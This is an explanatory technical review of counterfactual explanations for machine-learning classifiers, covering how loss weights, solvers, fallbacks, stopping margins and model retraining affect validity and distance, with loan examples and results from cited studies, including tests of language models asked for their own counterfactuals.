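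The searches that really did fail need not have been stuck in local minima created by a trade-off. At a weight of 0, no distance term holds the search back, so it can stall only because of the shape of the network's own output, such as at a peak in the probability below the threshold or in a flat region. *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2026), which applies a similar search to networks whose links can join more than two nodes, reports that counterfactuals are harder to find when the model is overconfident. The loss is then nearly flat, so the search needs a higher learning rate or many more steps. The paper's method sets the learning rate from the steepness of the loss and the number of steps left.

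ADAM already compensates for small gradients, but not for a gradient of zero, which rounding can produce in RoCELib's program. If an input's score is above about 17, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1. When the search is meant to lower that score, the computed gradient of the cross-entropy is then zero, and the search never moves. A very confident network could therefore produce failures that look like local minima. It isn't clear from the study how often this happened.

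In either case, the fault may lie with the program more than with the 2017 method, whose random restarts might have rescued some of these searches. RoCELib's program returns wherever its single attempt ended, even if the decision hasn't flipped. (It also prints "Failed!" whenever the final class is 0, including when 0 was the desired class.)

Repeating the settings test on complete inputs would separate the effect of errors in the estimates from that of the search. With nothing to estimate, validity and recourse validity are equal, so any remaining failures would come from the search. If validity on the power-plant data then rose to nearly 100 per cent at a weight of 0, errors in the estimates would be the main reason for the ceiling. If it stayed near 80 per cent, the search would be the cause, as Leofante and colleagues argue.

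### A sweep in which the weight matters throughout

The weight had a much steadier effect in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, which tested five validity weights from 1 to 2 and five cost weights from 0.2 to 0.6. Validity traded off against cost across the whole range, and a cost weight of about 0.4 often gave a good compromise.

One reason for the difference is that DensityFlow trains a generator, a neural network that moves any input along a continuous path towards the desired class, instead of searching separately for each person. The training loss adds the cross-entropy at the end of the path, a penalty for the movement, and a penalty for ending in a region where examples of the desired class are rare. Every path runs for a fixed time, even if the decision flips earlier, so the balance between these terms determines where it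 ends. In this respect the method resembles RoCELib's program with a margin of 0.5 or more, where Leofante and colleagues also found that the weight mattered.

Once the generator is trained, DensityFlow makes 30 attempts for each person from slightly different starting points and returns the valid one closest to the person's original data. If none is valid, it returns the closest attempt. This selection removes some unnecessary distance, but it can't produce a valid counterfactual if the weights have made all 30 paths too short.

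The measure of validity also makes the trade-off more gradual. DensityFlow's counterfactuals are tested on seven models, including a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, and validity is the average share of them that give the desired class. These models put the decision boundary in slightly different places, so moving a counterfactual a little farther may produce the desired class in one more model. With a single model and complete data, any movement past the threshold adds distance without improving validity. Leofante and colleagues tested a single network, but missing values have a similar effect to multiple models, because the distance needed to reach the desired class varies from one input to the next.

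*FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) tried 14 combinations of weights on 15 inputs and found no effect on validity, which was 1.000 every time. After the optimisation, its method runs a fallback that guarantees the flip whatever the weights are. The weights could affect only the form of the explanation, and that effect was small, with the average number of changed features ranging from 1.8 to 2.5.

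## Methods that require the flip instead of rewarding it

In the 2017 loss, a shorter distance can make up for a missed target. The main alternative makes the flip a condition that every result must meet, and minimises only the distance:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≥ *t*,

where *t* is the decision threshold. There is no prediction term, so no weight can trade validity away. Equation 2, taken literally, also imposes a condition, but it demands a score of exactly *y*′. *ACE* (2025) likewise asks for a score of exactly 0.5. The inequality accepts any score on the applicant's side of the threshold.

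Gradient descent can't use this condition directly, because a yes-or-no decision has no slope to follow. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, instead use a mixed-integer solver, a program that minimises a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers.

### A network as a list of constraints

The method works on networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the units that give a score made of linear pieces. Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. The encoding gives each unit a binary variable *b*, which is 1 when the unit is on. If *z* is the unit's input, and *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest values *z* can take, the output *a* must satisfy

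*a* ≥ 0, *a* ≥ *z*, *a* ≤ *ub*, *a* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − *b*).

When *b* is 0, *a* ≥ 0 and *a* ≤ *ub* force *a* = 0, and since *a* ≥ *z*, *z* ≤ 0. When *b* is 1, the last constraint becomes *a* ≤ *z*, which together with *a* ≥ *z* gives *a* = *z*. The constraints therefore describe the unit exactly.

Suppose that a lender's network looks only at monthly card spending *x*, in hundreds of pounds, from 0 to 10. Unit A has the input *x* − 2 and unit B has the input *x* − 5. The score is A's output, minus twice B's output, minus 1, and the lender approves at 0 or above. An applicant who spends £100 a month has a score of −1. Both units are off, so the score is flat around the applicant and a gradient search that starts there never moves. The solver has four combinations to consider:

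| Unit A | Unit B | Spending | Score | Closest approved input | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | £0 to £200 | −1 | none | – |
| on | off | £200 to £500 | *x* − 3 | £300 | 2 |
| on | on | £500 to £1,000 | 7 − *x* | £500 | 4 |
| off | on | impossible | – | none | – |

The solver can find the answer, £300, by branch and bound, without working through the whole table. It first lets each *b* be a fraction, which turns the task into an ordinary linear problem. The solution is £125, with unit A one-eighth on. No real unit can be partly on, but the result proves that every counterfactual is at least 0.25 away. The solver then splits the problem in two. No input gets the loan with A off, so the solver only has to find the closest input that gets it with A on, which is £300, with B off. No other branch remains, so this is the closest counterfactual.

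The bounds *l* and *u* affect how much work the solver has to do. If spending could go up to £10,000, *u* for unit A would rise from 8 to 98 and the first estimate would drop from 0.25 to 0.02. An estimate that low rules out very little, so on a larger network the solver would have to explore more branches.

### What the solver guarantees and how long it takes

If the solver finishes, it either returns a valid counterfactual that is the closest possible, up to a small numerical tolerance, or proves that none exists. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports four cases in which no permitted change to the input would flip the decision. A failed gradient search does not show whether a counterfactual exists.

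The user still has to choose a distance measure and a margin. Pal and colleagues required a margin of 0.0001 because the closest valid input usually lies on the threshold, where a rounding error could undo the flip.

The main drawback is running time. Each unit that could be either on or off can double the number of combinations, so 20 such units allow up to about a million. A unit needs no binary variable if the bounds show that it is always on or always off, but the bounds loosen with depth. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, two inputs range from −1 to 2. One unit adds them, and another adds them and reverses the sign. Before any ReLU, the two units always sum to 0, but bounds calculated layer by layer allow anything from −6 to 6. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) report in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that bounds calculated this way typically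 grow exponentially with the number of layers.

MIP-EXP, one of Mohammadi and colleagues' programs, keeps the bounds tight by searching a narrow band of distances around the person. It doubles the distance until it finds a counterfactual, then narrows the band to find the closest one. On networks with two layers of ten units, their solver-based methods found closer counterfactuals than DiCE in less time. DiCE also failed on 2 of 500 inputs from the Adult dataset.

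On deeper networks for the COMPAS data, numerical errors in the solver caused failures that are impossible in theory. MIP-EXP found counterfactuals for 93.7 per cent of inputs on average, compared with 96.4 per cent for DiCE. A second program, which minimises the distance directly, reached 99.1 per cent.

Pal and colleagues ran MIP-EXP on larger networks, with 64 units in each layer and a limit of 60 seconds per search. These are the results for an L1 distance, with 600 searches at each depth:

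| Layers | Valid counterfactual found | Proved to be the closest | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 81.0% | 46.8% | 60 seconds |
| 8 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 60 seconds |

On the deeper networks, whether the applicant gets a counterfactual depends largely on the time limit. If the solver runs out of time before finding a valid input, it returns nothing. This is safer than the way the 2017 method fails, because the lender can't mistake an invalid result for an explanation.

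The solver also needs a model that linear constraints can describe. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) lists exact formulations for linear models, decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks. The formulations for trees are especially useful because trees have no useful gradient. *CONFEX* (2025) explains that sigmoid and softmax layers, which produce probabilities, don't fit this form. The program can leave out such a layer if it comes last, because the scores that enter it already determine the decision. If a network has smooth curves in its inner layers, the constraints can only approximate it, and a counterfactual that is valid for the approximation may be invalid for the network. The solver also needs every weight in the network, so an outsider who can only send queries can't use it.

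### A loss that switches off at the flip

Research on adversarial examples had already produced a compromise between a strict condition and a squared error. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class. They found the condition too hard to impose directly, so they minimised

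*d*(*x*, *x*′) + *c* · max(0, *Z*other − *Z*target).

*Z*target is the network's score for the chosen class, before conversion to a probability, and *Z*other is the highest score of any other class. The constant *c* multiplies the prediction term, as λ does in the 2017 loss. Once the chosen class has the highest score, the prediction term is zero, so only the distance is left to reduce.

Like the exact penalties described earlier, this term keeps a constant slope until it reaches zero. The applicant in the linear example scores −1 against a threshold of 0, so any *c* above 1 brings the search to the threshold. A squared error would fall short of it at every λ. With *c* at 0.5, the search stops halfway, at −0.5.

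The two losses also treat overshooting differently. Suppose the applicant's only possible change is to close a second account, which would take the score from −1 to 2. The squared error from a target of 0 would rise from 1 to 4, so the 2017 loss would be lower with the account left open, however large λ was. Carlini and Wagner's term would fall from 1 to 0. They also allow a margin κ, with which the term keeps falling until the chosen class leads by κ.

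In 2016, Carlini and Wagner tried values of *c* from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The search rarely succeeded with *c* below 0.1. With *c* above 1 it always succeeded, but it changed the images more than necessary. In the linear example, raising *c* further would not move the minimum. But on a real network, a large *c* makes the first steps of gradient descent follow the direction that lowers the prediction term fastest, and the search can end at a poor local minimum.

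They looked for the smallest *c* that worked, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each. In 70 per cent of cases, the resulting distance was within 5 per cent of the best found at any *c*, and in 98 per cent it was within 30 per cent. Alibi's search for the largest passing μ follows the same principle.

A loss that becomes zero at the flip can still fail to produce one if it uses probabilities. One of the seven losses they compared was max(0, 0.5 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the target class. With the target class chosen at random, it succeeded on 55 to 71 per cent of images, depending on how the program kept pixel values in range. The loss based on scores succeeded on all of them. The probability loss has a tiny slope at the start, as a squared error in the probability does. The search therefore needs a *c* of about a million on average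 to start moving, which is far too large once it is under way.

### A fallback after the search

A program can also guarantee validity by falling back on a known valid answer. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* uses this approach, which is why the weights had no effect on validity. The method starts with a patient whom a random forest (a collection of decision trees) has classified as benign, and looks for changes that would make the prediction malignant. If three attempts fail, it finds the most similar malignant case on record and copies that case's values into the patient's data one feature at a time until the prediction flips. At worst, it copies every feature, which makes the patient's data identical to the recorded case.

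The guarantee holds only if the forest classifies the recorded case as malignant. The forest missed 4.8 per cent of malignant cases in the test data, so the program should choose a case by the forest's prediction, not the patient's diagnosis.

After the main search, another step tries to restore each changed feature to its original value and keeps the restoration if the prediction stays flipped. This step doesn't use the weights either, and it did more than they did to keep explanations short. In a separate test on 60 inputs, turning it off raised the average number of changed features from 2.37 to 5.05.

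Across the 14 weight settings, closeness varied only from 0.889 to 0.911, on a scale where 1 means no change. Unexpectedly, the fewest features changed when the weights on validity and closeness were high, which left a low weight on changing few features because the three weights add up to 1. This may be due to chance, since there were only 15 inputs.

With no failures in 15 inputs, the true failure rate could also be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Using the same inputs in all 14 settings doesn't make the sample larger. More fundamentally, the fallback would have hidden any failure of the search itself. A count of how often the fallback ran would show whether the weights affected the search, but the paper doesn't report one. It also gives the dataset's size as 312 patients in one place and 500 in another.

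*ConceptCF* (2026), a method for time series, includes a known valid answer among its first candidates: the most similar example from another class. Its evolutionary search repeatedly alters the candidates and keeps the best, so the best candidate can never be worse than that example. However, the proof requires a "sufficiently large" penalty on invalid candidates, so the guarantee still depends on a weight. A program that discarded invalid candidates when choosing its final answer would not need this weight.

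### The case for keeping the penalty

A penalty needs only gradients and a standard optimiser, so it works on large differentiable models that a solver could not handle. Pal and colleagues' version of the 2017 method, with ten restarts and a growing λ, found valid counterfactuals in 93.0 per cent of 9,000 searches on networks of 2 to 32 layers. A counterfactual counted as valid only if it flipped the decision and respected limits on which features may change, and how. The median search took 1.6 seconds. At eight layers, with an L1 distance, the method succeeded in 78 to 100 per cent of searches, depending on the dataset, compared with 2 to 87 per cent for MIP-EXP on the same datasets.

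The remaining failures are easy to detect because checking a counterfactual takes a single run of the model. If the decision hasn't flipped, the program can raise λ, move the target farther past the threshold or start again from another point. If every retry fails, it can exit without returning a counterfactual.

DASH, the method that Pal and colleagues propose, uses a fast search with a final check and no penalty. It tries many candidate changes at once, using the network's slope to estimate the distance to the boundary, and returns only an input that has passed the check. It then moves that input back towards the original and keeps the closer version only if that passes too. DASH found valid counterfactuals in 99.4 per cent of the 9,000 searches, with a median time of 0.06 seconds. In the 3,448 cases where a solver had proved which counterfactual was closest, DASH always found a valid one,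 and 82.7 per cent of the time it was within 1 per cent of the shortest distance.

*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also defends the penalty because a fixed weight still produces an answer when a strict condition has no solution. That answer may be useful to a researcher studying a model. But if no permitted change would get a loan applicant approved, the applicant is better off knowing that than receiving a suggestion that fails.

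The stronger argument against the penalty is that checking that a counterfactual is valid does not ensure that it is close to the input. On the Adult data, the closest possible counterfactual under the L1 distance was proven for 187 inputs. The 2017 method found a valid counterfactual for 182 of them, but the median distance of those counterfactuals was 2.6 times the shortest possible.

### What a valid counterfactual can still lack

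Other methods with high validity can also return distant counterfactuals. NICE, which copies features from a similar example much as the breast-cancer fallback does, found a valid counterfactual in 98.9 per cent of Pal and colleagues' searches. Only 14.6 per cent of its searches found a valid one within 5 per cent of the shortest distance that any of the fast methods found.

A close counterfactual may be implausible. For each counterfactual, Pal and colleagues looked at the five most similar people in the training data and counted how many the model placed in the desired class. For DASH on Adult, with eight layers and an L1 distance, every counterfactual was valid, but the median count was zero, meaning that for at least half of the counterfactuals, the model gave all five of these people the unwanted decision.

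A counterfactual that is valid at one input also doesn't show the applicant which of their other circumstances matter. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use solvers to find explanations that guarantee the flip for a whole set of inputs. Their example, recast as a loan, is a lender who approves anyone with collateral, and anyone with both a job and a guarantor. For an applicant who has only a job, offering collateral and finding a guarantor are both valid. Collateral is enough whatever else changes, but the guarantor helps only while the applicant keeps the job. Their explanations specify which features must stay as they are.

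Finally, Leemann and colleagues consider a bank where human experts see the model's score but make the decision themselves. If a change raises the score by exploiting a weakness in the model, the experts could remain unconvinced and still refuse the applicant. In the paper's experiments, the choice of model often did more to prevent this than the choice of distance measure, and accurate, robust models gave better results.

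## Whether a valid counterfactual survives small changes

A counterfactual just past the threshold is valid for the exact input it describes. But the applicant needs the approval months later, when their figures may differ slightly from those in the explanation and the model may have been retrained. A larger stopping margin can make the advice more likely to work, though it also requires a larger change.

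### Small changes to the input

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks for which a small change in a person's data leads the search to a much closer counterfactual. They imagine a lender who wants to favour men but must pass a fairness audit, which compares how much refused men and refused women would have to change to get a loan. Training produces both the network and one small shift to the data. The training objective favours accurate predictions, similar average distances to a counterfactual in both groups, and short distances when the search starts from the shifted data of the favoured group. The auditor sees equal treatment, while the lender can apply the shift to give someone an easier way to get a loan. In one example, the shift changes a man's age by half a year.

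A small shift in a person's data can lead to a much closer counterfactual because a search on a nonlinear model can settle in different local minima. The search may end at a distant minimum from the person's real data but reach a nearby one from the shifted data.

Slack and colleagues tested four methods on two datasets. Communities and Crime covers violent crime in American communities and has 99 numerical features, and majority-black communities were the disadvantaged group. In German Credit, the search used seven numerical features, and women were the disadvantaged group. The table gives average distances for the favoured group.

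| Method | Communities and Crime, real data | Communities and Crime, shifted data | Reported reduction | Reported reduction, German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 2017 method with a different distance | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.3 times | 2.0 times |
| Prototypes | 22.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 times | 2.2 times |
| DiCE | 42.6 | 9.6 | 4.5 times | 2.0 times |

The twentyfold reduction is partly due to the long distances that the manipulated network produces for people who don't get the shift. With a normally trained network, the 2017 method gave an average distance of 19.1 for the same group, about 11 times the distance with the manipulated network and the shift. The German Credit figures are not quite consistent. The printed distances for the 2017 method are 5.08 and 3.16, a 1.6-fold reduction.

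All of these counterfactuals were valid, because Slack and colleagues kept adjusting the weight until the decision flipped. With DiCE, they started the distance weight at 10 and divided it by ten each time. With the other three methods, they started λ at 1 and doubled it each time. But the counterfactuals were not the smallest possible changes. The search missed a much closer valid input, so a larger stopping margin would not have helped.

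The size of the reduction depended heavily on where the search started. On Communities and Crime, the 2017 method still showed a reduction of 16.9 times when it started from the average of the accepted cases. This fell to 4.3 times with a random starting point, and to 1.2 times when the search started from the person's own data with random noise added. On German Credit, a random start did better than added noise, at 1.07 times against 1.38. The random restarts in the 2017 paper should therefore give some protection that a single search from the person's own data lacks.

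Slack and colleagues also found that the manipulation worked less well when the search could change fewer features, or when the network had a quarter of the parameters. The smaller network was less accurate, though, at 72 per cent instead of 80.

### Small deviations from the advice

Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, consider a person who follows the advice but doesn't match it exactly. Someone told to earn $500 more might get a raise of $505 or $499.95. They measure the share of such deviations that lead back to the unwanted decision, and call it the recourse invalidation rate.

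With a linear model, the rate is easy to calculate. Let the counterfactual have a score of *s*, with the threshold at 0, and let the person miss each feature by a random amount ε. The final score is *s* + *w*·ε. If the noise is symmetric, it lowers the score as often as it raises it, so at *s* = 0 half of the people who follow the advice fail. If each error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the failure rate is

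1 − Φ(*s* / (σ‖*w*‖)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*, and ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of *W*.

In the loan example, the score is (*x* − 45)/10, with income *x* in thousands of pounds. Suppose that applicants miss the income they aim for by a standard deviation of £2,000. Then σ‖*w*‖ is 0.2, and an applicant who starts at £30,000 faces these choices:

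| Advised income | Raise | Probability at the counterfactual | Stopping margin | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £45,000 | £15,000 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| £46,000 | £16,000 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 31% |
| £47,000 | £17,000 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 16% |
| £49,000 | £19,000 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.3% |
| £51,000 | £21,000 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.1% |

The first £2,000 of extra income lowers the failure rate by 34 percentage points, the next £2,000 by 14, and the last £2,000 by 2. Pawelczyk and colleagues derive this trade-off for any linear model. For this applicant, lowering the failure rate by one percentage point takes about £50 of extra income at the threshold, £83 at a failure rate of 16 per cent, and £370 at 2.3 per cent.

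They also rearrange the formula to find the target score that gives the 2017 method a failure rate of *r*, which is σ‖*w*‖Φ⁻¹(1 − *r*). For a failure rate of 5 per cent, the target here is 0.33, or £48,290. This assumes that the search reaches its target exactly. With an L1 distance in thousands of pounds and a distance weight μ of 0.01, the search stops 0.05 short, at £47,790, and the failure rate is 8 per cent. Anyone who sets the target this way therefore has to add the shortfall to it.

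The proposed method, PROBE, adds a third term to the loss, which penalises a counterfactual if its estimated failure rate is above the rate the user chose. For curved models, it estimates the failure rate from the slope at the counterfactual. The printed pseudocode has an error in its stopping rule. The search continues only while the failure rate is too high *and* the score is below 0, so it would stop as soon as the score reached 0, with a failure rate of about 50 per cent. In the accompanying text, the search continues until the decision has flipped and the failure rate is low enough, and the results suggest that the experiments did this.

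In those experiments, the 2017 method's advice failed 43 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset and model. With a chosen failure rate of 35 per cent, PROBE's advice failed 24 to 35 per cent of the time. The accompanying increase in average distance varied widely. On logistic regression for the Give Me Some Credit data, the failure rate fell from 45 to 24 per cent while the average distance rose from 0.49 to 0.60. On a neural network for Adult, the failure rate fell from 50 to 35 per cent while the distance rose from 0.30 to 1.43.

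The noise in this test had a standard deviation of a tenth of each feature's range. If it affected all 14 features of the Adult data, the errors would add up to about 1.1 on average, whereas the 2017 method advised a total change of only 0.62 for logistic regression. People whose errors are larger than the advised change have hardly followed the advice, so the figures near 50 per cent probably overstate how often careful applicants would fail.

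*On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) sets a stricter standard by requiring the advised action to work for every plausible version of the person's data. If the lender's record of the applicant's income could be wrong by up to £2,000, the lender must advise a raise of £17,000, which is enough even for someone who really earns £28,000. A margin protects against errors in estimated missing values in the same way. The standard leaves no risk within the stated limits, but the applicant needs the larger raise even if the worst case is unlikely.

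### Retraining the model

A lender may also replace the model before the applicant returns. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested eight methods, including the 2017 method, on four datasets. They trained five networks per dataset and made 200 altered versions of each network, in eight groups. Some versions had different random starting weights or a different architecture. Others were trained on resampled, reduced, enlarged or partly mislabelled data, or with other training settings. For the last group, they made small random changes to the trained network's weights.

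At least 99.9 per cent of the 2017 method's counterfactuals were valid for the original network. The share that got the desired decision from the altered networks averaged 68 per cent on the breast-cancer data, 59 per cent on diabetes, 60 per cent on wine quality and 52 per cent on HELOC, a credit dataset.

These rates are low even though the altered networks made nearly the same predictions as the originals. Retraining on resampled data, the alteration with the largest effect, changed only 4.9 per cent of decisions on ordinary test cases. But two similar models are most likely to disagree near the threshold, where these counterfactuals lie. If the new model's score at such a point is as likely to be lower as higher, about half the counterfactuals fail, as they do with noisy actions.

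The way Kostrzewa and Zięba tuned the 2017 method may have left its counterfactuals with little margin past the decision boundary. They tried three values of λ and two learning rates, and kept the settings with the highest validity on the original network. They broke ties, such as between settings that flip every decision, by choosing the one whose counterfactuals were closest to the original inputs.

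On HELOC, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Still valid after a model change | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| Nearest accepted example | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 1.367 |

APΔS searches for a margin large enough for the counterfactual to survive small random changes to the network's weights. Its counterfactuals were both closer and more reliable than the 2017 method's, though it returned none for 1 per cent of applicants. A better search can therefore add some safety without adding distance. Beyond that point, more safety requires more distance. But the strict version of RobX moved people 43 per cent farther than the other version without a measurable gain in safety.

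Distance alone doesn't reliably predict whether a counterfactual will fail. Using the nearest accepted example as the counterfactual required about as large a change as BetaRCE did, but 17 per cent of those counterfactuals failed. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) had already found the same when a deep network changes. The network's confidence around the counterfactual, and how slowly its output changes there, are better predictors.

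APΔS did much worse on the breast-cancer data, where only 58.5 per cent of its counterfactuals survived. One reason may be how Kostrzewa and Zięba set the limit on the weight changes that it guards against. They briefly trained copies of the network on a reserve of new data and used the largest change in any weight as the limit. The breast-cancer reserve had 57 cases, enough for eight training steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, ADAM moves a weight by roughly 0.001 per step, so eight steps would give a largest change of about 0.008, and they measured just under that. The HELOC reserve allowed 104 steps, and the largest change was about 0.048. The size of the reserve therefore affected how large a weight change APΔS guarded against. This can't be the whole explanation, because the limit on the diabetes data was almost as small and 83.5 per cent of the counterfactuals survived.

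### Asking several models to agree

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) presents CROCE, a method for finding counterfactuals that would stay valid under many retrained models. CROCE trains 40 models on resampled data and averages their probabilities for each training example. It then learns where real examples lie at each level of average probability, and searches for a nearby input that would be typical at or above a level γ that the user chooses.

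They varied γ from 0.55 to 0.95 on the diabetes and HELOC data. Reliability rose throughout, but most of the gain came by 0.7 or 0.8, and higher values mainly added distance. For a neural network on HELOC, tested on models trained on different samples, the results were:

| Required level γ | Still valid | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 92.9% | 2.20 |
| 0.80 | 96.6% | 2.56 |
| 0.90 | 97.7% | 3.25 |

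Moving from 0.70 to 0.80 adds 3.7 percentage points and increases the distance by 16 per cent. Moving from 0.80 to 0.90 adds only 1.1 points and increases the distance by another 27 per cent.

The paper describes γ as the minimum share of models that should agree, but the program uses their average probability instead. An average of 0.70 could mean that every model gives 0.70 and all approve the applicant, or that 60 per cent of the models give 0.98 and the rest give 0.28, so four in ten refuse. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) addresses this by requiring both a high average probability and a low variance across plausible models. A stopping margin on a single model doesn't directly ensure either, because that model's probability doesn't show how much other models would differ from it.

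### When the population changes

The population stayed the same in these retraining tests, but in practice the relationship between people's data and the outcome can also change over time, which is called concept drift. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) trained classifiers on 1,000 artificial cases, generated counterfactuals with RobX, and then updated the classifiers on 2,000 more cases while this relationship gradually changed.

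In one set of artificial data, the true boundary between the classes slowly rotated. By the end, only 29 per cent of counterfactuals that had not been updated were still valid for logistic regression, and 35 per cent for a decision tree that adapts to new data, though the tree's result varied greatly between the five runs. On a second set, the figures were 75 and 71 per cent, and on a third almost none became invalid.

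RobX is designed to leave a safety margin, yet validity on the rotating data fell well below one half. Unlike random retraining, which moves the boundary in either direction, drift can keep moving it the same way until it passes any fixed margin. The study also leaves out people whom the updated model would accept as they are, so the boundary is more likely to have moved farther from those who remain.

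Kostrzewa and colleagues propose repairing the counterfactuals as the model changes. After every ten new cases, their program looks for counterfactuals whose probability has fallen below 0.6. It moves each one a small step in a direction that combines a correction towards the desired class with a pull back towards the person's original data. This kept validity between 95 and 100 per cent.

The repair has its own weight, which trades validity against closeness. When the correction towards validity and the pull towards closeness had equal weights, average validity was 85 per cent for one version of the repair and 79 per cent for the other. Doubling the weight on the correction raised both to 99 per cent, and increasing it further mostly added distance. Equal weights probably do badly because the correction and the pull are then equally strong and often point in nearly opposite directions, so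 they largely cancel.

Repair keeps the explanation up to date by changing the advice. An applicant who has spent a year working towards £45,000 and then learns that the figure is now £48,000 has a valid counterfactual again but still does not have the loan.

### How much margin to ask for

The argument for a margin is that an applicant who follows the lender's advice and is refused again has wasted the effort. In the loan example, a raise of £17,000 instead of £15,000 lowers the risk of a second refusal from 50 to 16 per cent.

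The argument against advising £49,000 is that the current model doesn't require the extra £2,000. An applicant told to reach £49,000 may give up, or keep waiting at £46,000, when the lender would already say yes. An income of £49,000 would change the decision, but it is no longer the smallest change that would do so. Pawelczyk and colleagues would let each person choose an acceptable failure rate, since some people would rather take a risk than do more. But the rate depends on an estimate of the noise. If applicants typically miss their intended income by £4,000 instead of £2,000, the advice to reach £49,000 fails 16 per cent of the time rather than 2.3 per cent.

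Wachter and colleagues gave explanations three aims, and the best margin depends on the aim. The smallest change is better for understanding a decision because it shows where the model's threshold lies. It is also better for contesting a decision. Suppose the applicant earns £46,000 but the lender recorded £30,000 by mistake. A counterfactual income of £45,000 shows that correcting the record would change the decision, while one of £49,000 suggests that complaining is pointless.

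A margin serves the third aim, getting a different decision in future. In their 2017 paper, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell tie this aim to the "current decision-making model" and suggest two ways to keep the advice reliable without a margin. The lender could keep using the old model for that applicant, or promise in a contract to grant the loan if the applicant meets the stated terms within a set time. Either would move the risk of retraining from the applicant to the lender. That risk could be large, since nearly half of the 2017 method's counterfactuals on HELOC failed under the altered models in Kostrzewa and Zięba's test.

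Such a promise doesn't cover an applicant whose income falls short of £45,000, but that risk is easier to manage than the risk of the lender retraining its model without the applicant knowing, because applicants can check their payslips before they reapply.

Wachter and colleagues also recommend giving people several counterfactuals, and accept that the smallest change isn't always the most helpful. A lender could therefore tell the applicant that £45,000 would have been enough this time, and that £49,000 is a safer figure to aim for next year.

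## The same dependence on settings in other explanation methods

A user can get a counterfactual explanation from a language model by asking it what would have changed its answer, without choosing a λ, a tolerance or a learning rate. Other explanation methods produce edited images, a score for each feature, or a list of the concepts active inside a network. All of these methods depend on choices the user makes, sometimes without noticing.

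### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven language models this way. (Chris Russell co-wrote both this paper and the 2017 one.) The models judged whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task has two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could ask every model about every input and find where its decision changed and which valid counterfactual was closest.

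They then asked the model to revise the input so that its answer would change. One version of the request said only this. The other also asked for the smallest change that would work and explained how to measure it with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by the feature's range and averages the results. In the income task, for example, ages run from 17 to 96 and education has 24 levels, so making someone ten years older and raising their education by one level is a distance of (10/79 + 1/23)/2, or about 0.09.

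The results in the table are averages over the seven models. Excess distance is how much farther a valid answer is from the original input than the closest valid counterfactual is.

| Task | Validity, plain request | Excess distance | Validity, smallest change requested | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

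With the plain request, the models usually changed far too much. When asked to revise a house so that it would cost more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46 per cent of cases. That answer is nearly always valid, but the owner of a small house learns almost nothing from it about where the threshold lies.

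When asked for the smallest change, the models usually failed to flip the decision. The highest success rate was 67 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on income. The small excess distances in the last column make the models look better than they were, because they leave out the failures. Mayne and colleagues point out that a small edit succeeds mainly when the input is already near the boundary. On house prices, o3's answers flipped the decision for 40 per cent of inputs and did so with the smallest possible change for 24 per cent, which is more than half of the successes.

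The word "smallest" in the request acts like a high distance weight, but it can't be adjusted gradually. Mayne and colleagues tried 20 wordings of each request with Llama 3.3 70B, and none produced answers that were both valid and close.

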